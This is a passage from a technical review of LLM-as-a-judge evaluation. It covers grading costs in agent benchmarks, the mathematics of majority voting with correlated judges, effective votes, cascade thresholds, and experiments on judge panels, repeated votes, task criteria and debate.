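| SPA-Bench, which reads every screenshot with the actions marked | 21,900 | 90.6% |

The simple judge used about a sixth of SPA-Bench's tokens and was just as accurate. At Luna's input price of $0.20 per million tokens, the difference would be 0.07 to 0.44 cents per trajectory, ignoring the higher price of output. That is trivial for one verdict but not for a training run that needs millions. WebJudge, a three-stage method designed for web agents, used 20 times as many tokens as the simple judge and was 3.1 points less accurate.

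These figures come from adapted versions of the methods. SPA-Bench normally starts with a cheap text-matching step and calls a model only when the match is unclear. Wang and colleagues left that step out because it needs annotations that the other benchmarks lack, so the original SPA-Bench system may cost less per trajectory.

Increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model. But GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to 86.7% with 192 screenshots, which were shrunk to keep the total number of pixels the same.

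When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards for training an agent, delay matters too. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the wait by doing part of the judging while the agent is still working. After each action, a small model summarises what changed on the screen, using processors that would otherwise be idle while the computer carries out the next action. When the agent finishes, the model only has to read the summaries and look up individual screenshots as needed.

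All of this runs on one model with 9 billion parameters, which Wan and colleagues say is hundreds of times cheaper than a large commercial model. They tested it against human labels on 278 tasks they chose to be hard. They measured F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the successes and rarely mistakes a failure for a success. The small model scored 74.2, GPT-5.5 scored 77.9 and a human expert scored 82.2.

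### Grading bills in large benchmarks

Agents seldom produce one simple answer per benchmark task, and grading their results can be a major expense. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of $130.06 for grading three AI research systems on the 65 questions of ResearcherBench. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, returned 5,586 verdicts on individual criteria, at an average of 2.3 cents each. The system with the longest reports cost the most to grade.

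Gemini accounted for roughly $19 of the bill and Sonnet for $111, about six times as much. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, though the top two were too close to separate with confidence. Gemini gave all three higher scores, but without independent labels it is impossible to tell whether Gemini was too generous, Sonnet was too strict, or both. An evaluator who needed only the ranking could have used Gemini alone for $19, but this evidence is not enough to trust either judge's scores as accurate.

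Grading one submission in *PaperBench* (2025) cost about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini at 2025 prices. In this benchmark, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The rubrics divide the work into 8,316 requirements, an average of 416 per paper, and the judge checks each one in a separate call. Every call includes the paper, the full rubric and up to ten files from the agent's submission. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

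This works out to about 120,000 input tokens and 16 cents per verdict. Input tokens outnumber output tokens 25 to 1, so even with each output token priced at four to six times as much, input accounts for more than 80% of the cost. For a judge like this, caching the paper and the rubric would save far more than a compact verdict format.

*PaperBench* also compared judges' grades with human grades on attempts to reproduce five papers. Random guessing would give an F1 of 0.49 on this test.

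| Judge | Cost per submission | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as o3-mini and was clearly worse, while o1 cost almost 13 times as much as o3-mini and scored only 0.01 higher. The benchmark's main experiment ran each agent three times on every paper, so grading one agent at these rates would cost about $4,000 with o3-mini and $50,000 with o1. The alternative, expert grading, took tens of hours per paper.

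PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench, checks only whether the agent wrote the required code, not whether the code ran and reproduced the results. This cuts the grading cost to about $10 per submission but changes what the score measures. For agents based on o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

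## What mathematics says extra votes and stages can add

The cost of extra votes and stages is fairly predictable. The accuracy they add depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes, and simple models show how strong that effect is.

### Independent judges

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet analysed majority votes between two options. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right and that voters are independent, so one voter's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. The number of voters must be odd to avoid ties. If *p* is above one half, a larger panel is right more often, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

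If each judge is independently right 70% of the time, all three members of a panel are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five judges the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with nine, 90.1%. Returns diminish even in this ideal case. The second and third judges add an average of 4.2 percentage points each, while the sixth to ninth add 1.6.

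A close verdict is less likely to be right than these averages suggest. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). With *p* = 0.7, a 3–0 verdict is right 92.7% of the time, but a 2–1 or 5–4 verdict is right only 70% of the time.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no way of combining votes beats majority voting if the judges are independent and equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Real judges differ in accuracy, though, and using only the best one can be more accurate than taking a majority vote. If three independent judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is better than their average of 70% but almost 11 percentage points worse than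 the best judge alone.

The two weaker judges help only if they correctly outvote the best one more often than they wrongly outvote it. The product of their odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), must therefore exceed the best judge's odds. A judge with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so two equally good partners need odds of 3 to 1 each, or 75% accuracy, for the panel just to match that judge. A panel's average accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether voting helps. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an extreme case in the other direction, with three judges who are right 100%, 100% and 10% of the time. They also average 70%, but their majority is never wrong.

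### When judges share their errors

Some items are harder than others, and models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same ones. The beta-binomial model represents this with one extra number, ρ, the correlation between whether one judge is right on an item and whether another is. Each item gets its own probability *q* that a judge will be right about it, and the judges vote independently given that *q*. The model draws *q* from a beta distribution,

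*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), with *s* = 1/ρ − 1.

The average of *q* is *p*, so each judge is as accurate overall as before. A higher ρ spreads the values of *q* further apart. With *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, *s* is about 0.43 and the two parameters are 0.30 and 0.13. Both are below 1, so most values of *q* fall near 0 or 1. This means nearly all the judges are right about some items and nearly all are wrong about others. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found this two-peaked pattern in real groups of language models.

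For three judges, Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of AI stock-trading signals, derives the accuracy of the majority as

*p*(*p* + ρ(1 − *p*))(3 − 2*p* + ρ(2*p* − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

With both values at 0.7, this is 0.7 × 0.91 × 1.88 / 1.7, or 70.4%, so the two extra votes add less than half a percentage point. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for panels of any size, which is used to calculate the other figures below.

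| Correlation (ρ) | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 0.391 | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 70.8% |

Any positive correlation caps the accuracy of voting below 100%. On items where *q* is below one half, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. At ρ = 0.7, this is true of about 29% of items.

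Correlation between judges makes each extra correct verdict much more expensive. At GPT-6 Astra's fee of $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, adding two votes on each of 1,000 items costs $24.36. If the judges were independent and 70% accurate, those votes would yield 84 more correct verdicts, at 29 cents each. At a correlation of ρ = 0.7, they would yield between four and five, at about $5.50 each.

Yang and colleagues checked the model against panels made of repeated runs of one judge, where ρ was about 0.7 for some judges and above 0.9 for others. Predictions that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. Correcting for ρ reduced the median errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. But they estimated ρ from the same votes whose majority they were predicting, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. When ρ is above 0.9, assuming that voting changes nothing would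 also come close.

### What the correlation leaves open

Accuracy and correlation do not fully determine how well a majority performs. Consider 1,000 items and three judges, again with *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7. These values imply that the judges split 2–1 on 189 items and are unanimous on the other 811, but they don't determine which side is right when the judges split. The majority's accuracy is 76.3% if the pair is always right and 63.7% if the lone dissenter is always right, which is lower than the 70% accuracy of each judge alone.

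The beta-binomial model falls between these extremes. It predicts that the judges will be unanimously right on 603 items and unanimously wrong on 208, and that the majority will be right on 101 of the 189 splits. A unanimous verdict is right 74% of the time, compared with 93% for independent judges. A 2–1 verdict is right 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

The same counts limit a meta-judge that may only choose among the panel's verdicts. At least one judge is right on 792 items, so even a perfect meta-judge could not exceed 79.2% accuracy. To beat a simple vote, it has to get more than 101 of the 189 split items right, because the judges agree on the rest. A meta-judge that can write its own verdict does not have this limit, but it can also overturn correct unanimous verdicts.

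Other models of correlation give somewhat different answers. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses one in which an opinion leader sometimes sways voters. In a simple version, each judge copies a common source with probability 0.84 and otherwise judges independently. The source is right 70% of the time, and so is each judge. The correlation between two judges is again 0.7. A majority vote of three judges is right 70.6% of the time, but with nine judges this falls to 70.0%, because the majority of a larger panel matches the source more often. For AI judges, the common source could be a misconception they all picked up from similar training data.

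### Effective votes

A simpler summary converts a correlated panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. If *k* votes each have variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is φ, their mean has variance

(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The mean of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391.

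| Judges | Effective votes | Calls per effective vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 4.1 |

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. The averages in the last column make the later judges look more useful than they are. Going from five judges to nine adds 0.23 effective votes for four more calls per item, or about 17 calls for each further effective vote.

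Reducing the correlation between judges helps much more than adding judges. If φ were 0.2, three judges would provide 2.14 effective votes, almost as many as nine do at 0.391. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from finding judges that fail on different items than from adding similar ones. The choice of judges matters because the correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The formula treats all pairs as about equally correlated, but a second method without this assumption gave almost the same result for the nine judges, 2.16 effective votes.

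The number of effective votes describes the variance of an average, which is not enough to determine the accuracy of a majority. The three judges in the 1,000-item example have 1.25 effective votes no matter which side wins when they split, but their majority could be right anywhere from 63.7% to 76.3% of the time. An average with low variance can also be wrong, because averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

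### When a cascade beats its fallback judge

A panel can improve on one of its members only where the members disagree, and the same is true of a cascade. On escalated items, the cascade returns the fallback judge's verdict, so the two have the same accuracy there. Any difference comes from the items the cascade keeps. If the two judges are both right or both wrong about a kept item, it makes no difference which one decides. This leaves an exact accounting rule:

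gain over the fallback = share of items kept where only the cheap judge is right − share of items kept where only the fallback is right.

Both shares are fractions of all items, including the escalated ones. Li and colleagues apply the same accounting to individual items when they set a threshold. They score each labelled item 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the fallback is right and 0 otherwise, and the gain is the mean score.

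Suppose a cheap judge is right on 850 of 1,000 items and a fallback judge is right on 900. The cascade keeps the cheap judge's verdicts on the 700 items where it is most confident.

| | Kept | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 645 | 165 | 810 |
| Only the cheap judge right | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Only the fallback right | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All items | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

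The cascade gets 670 of the kept items and 245 of the escalated ones right, for a total of 915. That is 15 more than the fallback alone, which matches the rule (25 − 10 = 15). With Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the fallback, the cascade would cost $3.70 at their average fees, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

A similar rule, applied to the escalated items, gives a gain of 80 − 15 = 65 over the cheap judge. A cascade beats the best single judge only if both gains are positive. If the cheap judge is more accurate than the fallback, a cascade can beat the fallback without beating the cheap judge.

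The cascade can't improve on the fallback for the 90 items in the third row of the "Total" column, because the fallback already gets them right. It can gain only on the 40 items that the cheap judge alone gets right, so a perfect rule for choosing between the judges would get 940 items right.

Correlated errors reduce that potential. In the table, the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.42. If it were 0.75, with both judges as accurate as before, they would both be wrong on 95 items, and the cheap judge alone would be right on only 5. No threshold could gain more than half a percentage point over the expensive judge. The cascade could still save money, because accepting the cheap judge's verdict doesn't reduce accuracy on items where both judges are right or both are wrong. In Li and colleagues' 1,500 RewardBench comparisons, Jev was right on 60 that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, which limits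 any gain over GPT-6 Astra to 4 percentage points.

Small gains are also hard to confirm. In the example, 965 of the 1,000 items score 0, so the mean of 0.015 comes entirely from the other 35. With 100 labelled items, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point gain. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 1.5 points would take about 600 labelled items.

### Where to set the thresholds

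Escalating more items costs more, so the best threshold depends on what the extra accuracy is worth. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) works out the best thresholds for a cascade with any number of stages and a fixed budget. The experiments use models that answer benchmark questions, but the same mathematics applies to judges.

The condition applies to items exactly at a threshold, where the cascade could either keep the current verdict or escalate. For these items, Bouchard compares the expected gain in accuracy from escalating with the expected cost of everything that follows. At the optimum, the ratio of gain to cost is the same at every threshold.

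Suppose a three-stage cascade has a second judge that costs 0.06 cents per item and a third that costs 1.2 cents. The second judge passes on 20% of what it receives, so escalating an item from the first stage costs 0.06 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.3 cents on average. Suppose also that escalating a borderline item raises the chance of a correct verdict by 6 points at either threshold. Keeping one more item at the second stage saves 1.2 cents and loses 0.06 correct verdicts on average. The saving pays for escalating four more items from the first stage, which gains 0.24 correct verdicts. The evaluator should therefore escalate more items from the first stage and fewer from the second until both thresholds give the same gain in accuracy per dollar. The gains per dollar converge if less certain items benefit more from escalation, because each shift then lowers the benefit of escalating the next item from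 the first stage and raises it at the second.

With only two judges there is one threshold, and the condition becomes

fallback's accuracy at the threshold − cheap judge's accuracy at the threshold = λ × cost of a fallback call.

Here λ is the extra accuracy gained from one more unit of budget. An evaluator who can put a price on errors doesn't need a fixed budget. If a correct verdict is worth 10 cents more than a wrong one and a fallback call costs 1.2 cents, escalation pays for itself if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by at least 12 percentage points.

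The average benefit of escalation can be misleading. In the 1,000-item example, escalating 300 items produced 65 more correct verdicts than keeping them all, an average gain of almost 22 points per escalated item. That is well above 12, but the last items to cross the threshold may have gained much less. If they gained only 5 points each, the evaluator should escalate fewer items.

Any optimum inside the range of possible thresholds must satisfy the condition, but a threshold that satisfies it is not necessarily optimal. If confidence is a poor guide to the benefit of escalating, several thresholds may satisfy the condition, and the best policy may be to escalate everything or nothing. In practice, the condition works well as a search rule. Bouchard used it to adjust thresholds step by step, and the results on new questions were on average within 0.12 points of those from an exhaustive search.

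### Confidence that only tracks difficulty

A confidence score can predict a cheap judge's mistakes well and still be a poor guide to escalation, because escalating an item helps only if the fallback judge would do better on it. If low confidence simply marks items that are hard for every model, escalation adds the cost of a second judge that is also likely to get them wrong.

Bouchard makes this precise by comparing escalation based on confidence with escalation of the same number of items at random. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the advantage of a two-judge cascade is

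*v*₁(*A*₁ − ½) − *v*₂(*A*₂ − ½).

*A*₁ is the AUROC of the cheap judge's confidence. *A*₂ measures how well the same confidence separates the fallback's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ are each judge's accuracy multiplied by its error rate.

For the judges in the 1,000-item example, *v*₁ is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 and *v*₂ is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose *A*₁ is a very good 0.9. If the confidence score reflects only whether the cheap judge is right, *A*₂ is 0.7, because the two judges' errors overlap somewhat. The average advantage over random escalation is then 5.1 − 1.8 = 3.3 points. If the score instead reflects difficulty that both judges share, *A*₂ might also be 0.9, and the advantage falls to 5.1 − 3.6 = 1.5 points. An evaluator who measured only the usual AUROC would see no difference between the two scores. If the two judges are equally accurate, the advantage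 disappears when *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal.

Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores on five benchmarks. He held the AUROC for each model's own answers at 0.9 and gradually shifted what the scores reflected from the model's own correctness to shared difficulty, meaning how many of the other models failed on the question. When the scores reflected only the model's own correctness, allowing a third model raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the benchmarks. At the highest feasible weight on shared difficulty, it lowered accuracy slightly on all of them. Two-model cascades still beat the best affordable single model, but by less. On three benchmarks, the first stage of the longer cascades chose which questions to escalate slightly worse than chance.

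## Experiments with panels, repeated votes and debate

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced one large judge with three smaller models, partly to save money, and found that the panel did better across six datasets. According to Kohli, however, they compared the panel with the average individual judge. An evaluator who can identify the best single judge benefits from the extra calls only if the panel beats that judge.

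### Panels against their best member

Kohli gave a panel of nine models this harder test on 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two hypotheses. One hundred people labeled each item, and their most common answer is the reference label. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench.

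| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | +0.2 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | −6.5 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | −2.5 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | −2.8 |

These results are consistent with the 2024 finding. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points but was only about as accurate as its best one. Spread over the eight extra calls per item, the gain was about 0.6 points per call over the average judge but only 0.03 over the best.

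Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels that scored the panel, which favours that judge. This advantage could explain a small gap, but hardly one of 6.5 points on 1,000 items. Without labels, an evaluator has to guess which judge is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI and RewardBench but scored 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. A panel protects against a bad guess, but it is expensive because it adds eight calls to every item. Labelling a few hundred items is a one-time cost and would show whether one judge beats the panel by a margin as large as the one on SNLI.

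Smaller panels have done no better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* pooled the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by taking the middle one, or the majority on yes/no criteria. The paper compared this panel with the most accurate single judge among those three models and Jev. Across nine datasets, the panel tied with that judge on one and trailed it by 0.2 to 12.8 points on the other eight. The comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers chose it for its accuracy on the same items.

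The largest loss came on the ELLIPSE essays, where two judges with about 15% accuracy could outvote Gemini, which had about 30%. Adding Jev as a fourth member never helped significantly. All four judges were simultaneously wrong on 64% of the ELLIPSE ratings, so even a perfect rule for choosing among their verdicts would have reached only 36% accuracy.

A panel should have a better chance of beating its best member when its members are about equally accurate. Laddha and colleagues built ten three-judge panels from five small judges with accuracies between 88.2% and 89.6%. The panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. The best panel's gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of 0.12 points. It amounts to about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824, or one for every 3,300 extra calls. One member of that panel was a reasoning judge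 with a budget of 8,192 tokens, compared with 10 for Phi-4, so the panel would cost much more than three times as much as Phi-4 alone.

Part of this ceiling may come from the labels. The judges in this study see the correct answer, yet all five scored between 79.4% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The judges may all make the same mistakes, or the program that produced the reference labels may have made errors, which no panel could overcome.

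Panels can also do worse than a small model trained to score answers, known as a reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, while a panel of the language models that had helped annotate its training data scored 83.2%. The panel did better on JudgeBench and another test of objective correctness, but the reward model did better on most tests of subjective preference. For subjective tasks, then, an evaluator might use a panel once, to help label training data, and use the cheaper reward model from then on.

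### Hard items, contested labels or shared mistakes?

One objection to Kohli's analysis is that even judges with nothing in common would tend to fail together on hard items, so a high correlation does not necessarily mean that they share any particular flaw.

To test this, Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them and measured each judge's errors within each group. Kohli then simulated nine judges voting independently with those error rates. On MNLI, the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real one. Differences in difficulty between the three groups accounted for only 6.8% of that gap. With ten groups, they accounted for 13.5% on MNLI, and at least 66% of the gap remained on every dataset.

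A second test shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This kept each judge's accuracy and the effect of item difficulty but broke any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

Both tests measure difficulty by human disagreement, but an item that people find easy may still be hard for every model. The tests therefore rule out one explanation for the correlation without showing what causes it. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to add judges, because if an item is hard for all current models, another current model is unlikely to help.

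A second objection is that the judges may not be wrong. When people disagree about an item, the most common answer is a weak standard, and a different answer chosen by all nine judges may be defensible. The MNLI results partly support this objection. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. All nine judges missed the reference label on 51 items. Of these, 36 were in the third of items with the most disagreement, and 22 had no answer that half the people chose.

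But contested labels can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 clearest items, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and it had even fewer on RewardBench, where the labels don't come from a split vote. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100. These labels have only the item in common, so they show how much correlation contested items produce by themselves. The simulated panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. By the formula for effective votes, this implies an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges on the same datasets.

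The judges seem to share particular mistakes. In about half of the errors on the 51 items that all nine missed, the judges saw a contradiction where people saw none, although only 16.5% of the reference labels are contradictions. Using models from different developers didn't prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

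Kohli also tried weighting the same votes. Weighting judges by their accuracy changed the panel's result by at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A method that gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, still below the best judge, and lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Dropping a judge sometimes worked better than reweighting. On MNLI, removing any one of six members improved the panel, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro improved it most, by 1.3 points.

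The panel's votes give some indication of which verdicts to trust. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. But about one in 11 unanimous verdicts was still wrong, when only about one in 5,000 would be if the judges were independent.

### Asking the same judge again

Repeated runs of one judge are usually even more correlated than runs of different models. Yang and colleagues measured this on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. The correlation between runs was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. The smallest of these, Qwen3-1.7B, was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

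That increase is only eight items, which could easily be due to chance. Guessing would score about 50% on these comparisons, so the judge did no better than guessing, however many times it voted. If its votes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right only 43% of the time.

Repeated votes worked much better in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026). The experiment used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, each with a question and four answers, one of them correct. The judge saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. An item counted as correct only if the right answer had the highest average score, with no ties. The table shows how accuracy changed as each answer received more votes.

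| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one vote | 71.7% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| Gain from the second vote (points) | 5.6 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Gain from the third vote | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Average gain from the fourth and fifth | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Average gain from the sixth to eighth | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy with eight votes | 81.5% | 79.2% | 71.4% |

Each extra vote here requires four more scores, one for each answer. The second vote therefore added 1.4 to 2.1 points per extra score, and the last three added less than 0.2.

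Votes helped so much more here than on LLMBar partly because the judge scored answers in whole numbers, which are often too coarse for a single run to show a slight preference. Suppose a judge gives the better of two answers an 8 in 70% of runs and the other an 8 in 40%, and otherwise gives each a 7. If each answer is scored once, the better one wins 42% of the time, loses 12% and ties 46%. Over many runs, the better answer averages 7.7 and the other 7.4, so the better one wins consistently.

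The results fit this explanation. With eight votes instead of one, the share of items on which GPT-5.4's scores tied fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. If those figures cover all ties for first place, the share on which it scored a wrong answer highest rose from 7.9% to 14.0%, so the whole improvement came from breaking ties. The size of the gain then depends on counting ties as errors. With random tie-breaking, the 9.8-point gain would shrink to about 6 points if every tie involved all four answers, and to about 2 if every tie were between the right answer and one other. An evaluator who can break ties at random, or ask the judge to compare the tied answers directly, has less reason to pay for eight votes.

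The effect of temperature fits this explanation. A single vote was about equally accurate at every temperature. Averaging eight votes raised accuracy by 4.6 points at temperature zero and by 9.8 at temperature one, where scores vary more between runs and their average can separate answers more finely.

Eight votes cost only about five times as much as one, because Lail and Markham assume that a single request returns all eight replies, so the input is billed only once. Smaller models benefited most. GPT-5.4 mini with eight votes cost 1.2 times as much as one vote from GPT-5.4 and was 7.5 points more accurate. GPT-5.4 nano with eight votes almost matched the accuracy of one vote from GPT-5.4 at 40% of the cost. All of these judges ran with reasoning turned off, and Lail and Markham note that reasoning might reduce the same noise, leaving less for extra votes to correct.

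Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *IF-RewardBench* that repeated votes also improved rankings of whole sets of answers. Their benchmark has 842 instructions with about seven answers each, and judges rank the answers by how well they follow the instruction. Kendall's correlation measures how closely each ranking matches human judgments. It is 1 if the two agree on the order of every pair and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the correlations when the judge checks each answer against a list of requirements and when it compares whole answers in pairs.

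| Votes | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, pairs | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| 7 | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, and all four correlations fell slightly between seven votes and nine. For GLM-4.6 with a checklist, the first two extra votes added 0.019 each to the correlation, the next two added 0.012 each, and the rest added nothing.

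Switching to a better judge helped more. With one vote on the checklist task, GPT-5-mini scored 0.519 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.609, while people scored 0.755. A trained specialist, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, scored only 0.133 when it rated whole answers, about the same as one vote from Qwen-3-32B on pairs.

Repeated votes help when a judge usually leans towards the right answer but its verdicts vary from run to run, as with noisy scores from weaker models. They help little when the judge makes the same mistake every time. An evaluator can get some idea of which case applies by running the judge three or four times on a small sample, even without labels. If the verdicts hardly change, more votes can't make much difference. If they do change, the evaluator still needs labels to find out whether the majority is right more often than a single vote.

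### How much the criteria contribute

Lail and Markham's best result was 85.8%, which they describe as a gain of 13.5 points from combining repeated votes with task-specific criteria. The criteria are one sentence added to the prompt. For mathematics, that sentence is an instruction to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate.

The 13.5-point difference also reflects a change of model, since the 85.8% comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 72.3% baseline is one vote from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results for each model separate this effect from the others more clearly.

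| Judge | One vote | One vote with criteria | Eight votes | Eight votes with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | – | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | 84.8% | 85.8% |

For GPT-5.4, extra votes and criteria together added 11.9 points. The criteria account for 3.0 of these if they are added before the extra votes and 2.1 if they are added after, or roughly a fifth of the total. They are still by far the better value, because with one vote, the sentence stating the criteria raised the cost by roughly a tenth, while going from one vote to eight multiplied it by five. An evaluator should therefore try better instructions before paying for more votes.

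This saving has two limits. RewardBench 2 sorts its items into categories such as mathematics, safety and factual accuracy, so Lail and Markham could match the sentence to the item. A judge that handles mixed requests would first need some way to identify each request's category. The same sentence can also help one judge and harm another. With one vote, the mathematics criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics items from 61.2% to 73.2% but lowered Sonnet's from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight votes, it lowered Sonnet's from 89.0% to 75.3%. There were only 183 mathematics items, but a drop of almost 14 points is too large to explain by chance alone.

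Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge an example answer with its score, to anchor its scores. This added one or two points with a single vote and almost nothing with eight. The example and the extra votes seem to reduce the same noise, so there is little reason to use both.

### Debate

Laddha and colleagues also tested debate, in which three small judges decided whether an answer was correct, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. The debate ended early if all three agreed. If they still disagreed after the last round, the majority verdict stood. A debate that ran all five rounds took 18 model calls.

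None of the seven debates was as accurate as its strongest member working alone. Five used three copies of one model at different temperatures and scored 0.7 to 2.6 points below that model alone. The other two mixed different models and scored 2.1 and 3.3 points below the strongest one, though about a point above the average of the three.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong argument can win over a judge that was right. They may be correct, but comparing a debate's accuracy with that of its strongest member doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments, because weaker partners and higher temperatures could lower accuracy even in a simple vote. Laddha and colleagues limit their conclusion to this debate procedure and to yes/no verdicts. For open-ended evaluation, they cite *ChatEval* (Chan and colleagues, 2024), which found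 that debate helped.

Yang and colleagues found much larger changes in the opposite direction. When they paired a weak judge with a strong one on LLMBar, accuracy rose by 24 to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs of strong judges, or judges from the same family, gained 0.5 to 5 points.

The researchers warn against crediting these gains to debate. Their software counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the judge's previous verdict. It didn't save the original replies or record how many verdicts were unreadable. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, but the software can't read 40% of its first-round verdicts. If A is correct half the time, the first round will score 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. If every verdict in the next round is readable, accuracy will rise to 90% even if every judge repeats its first verdict.

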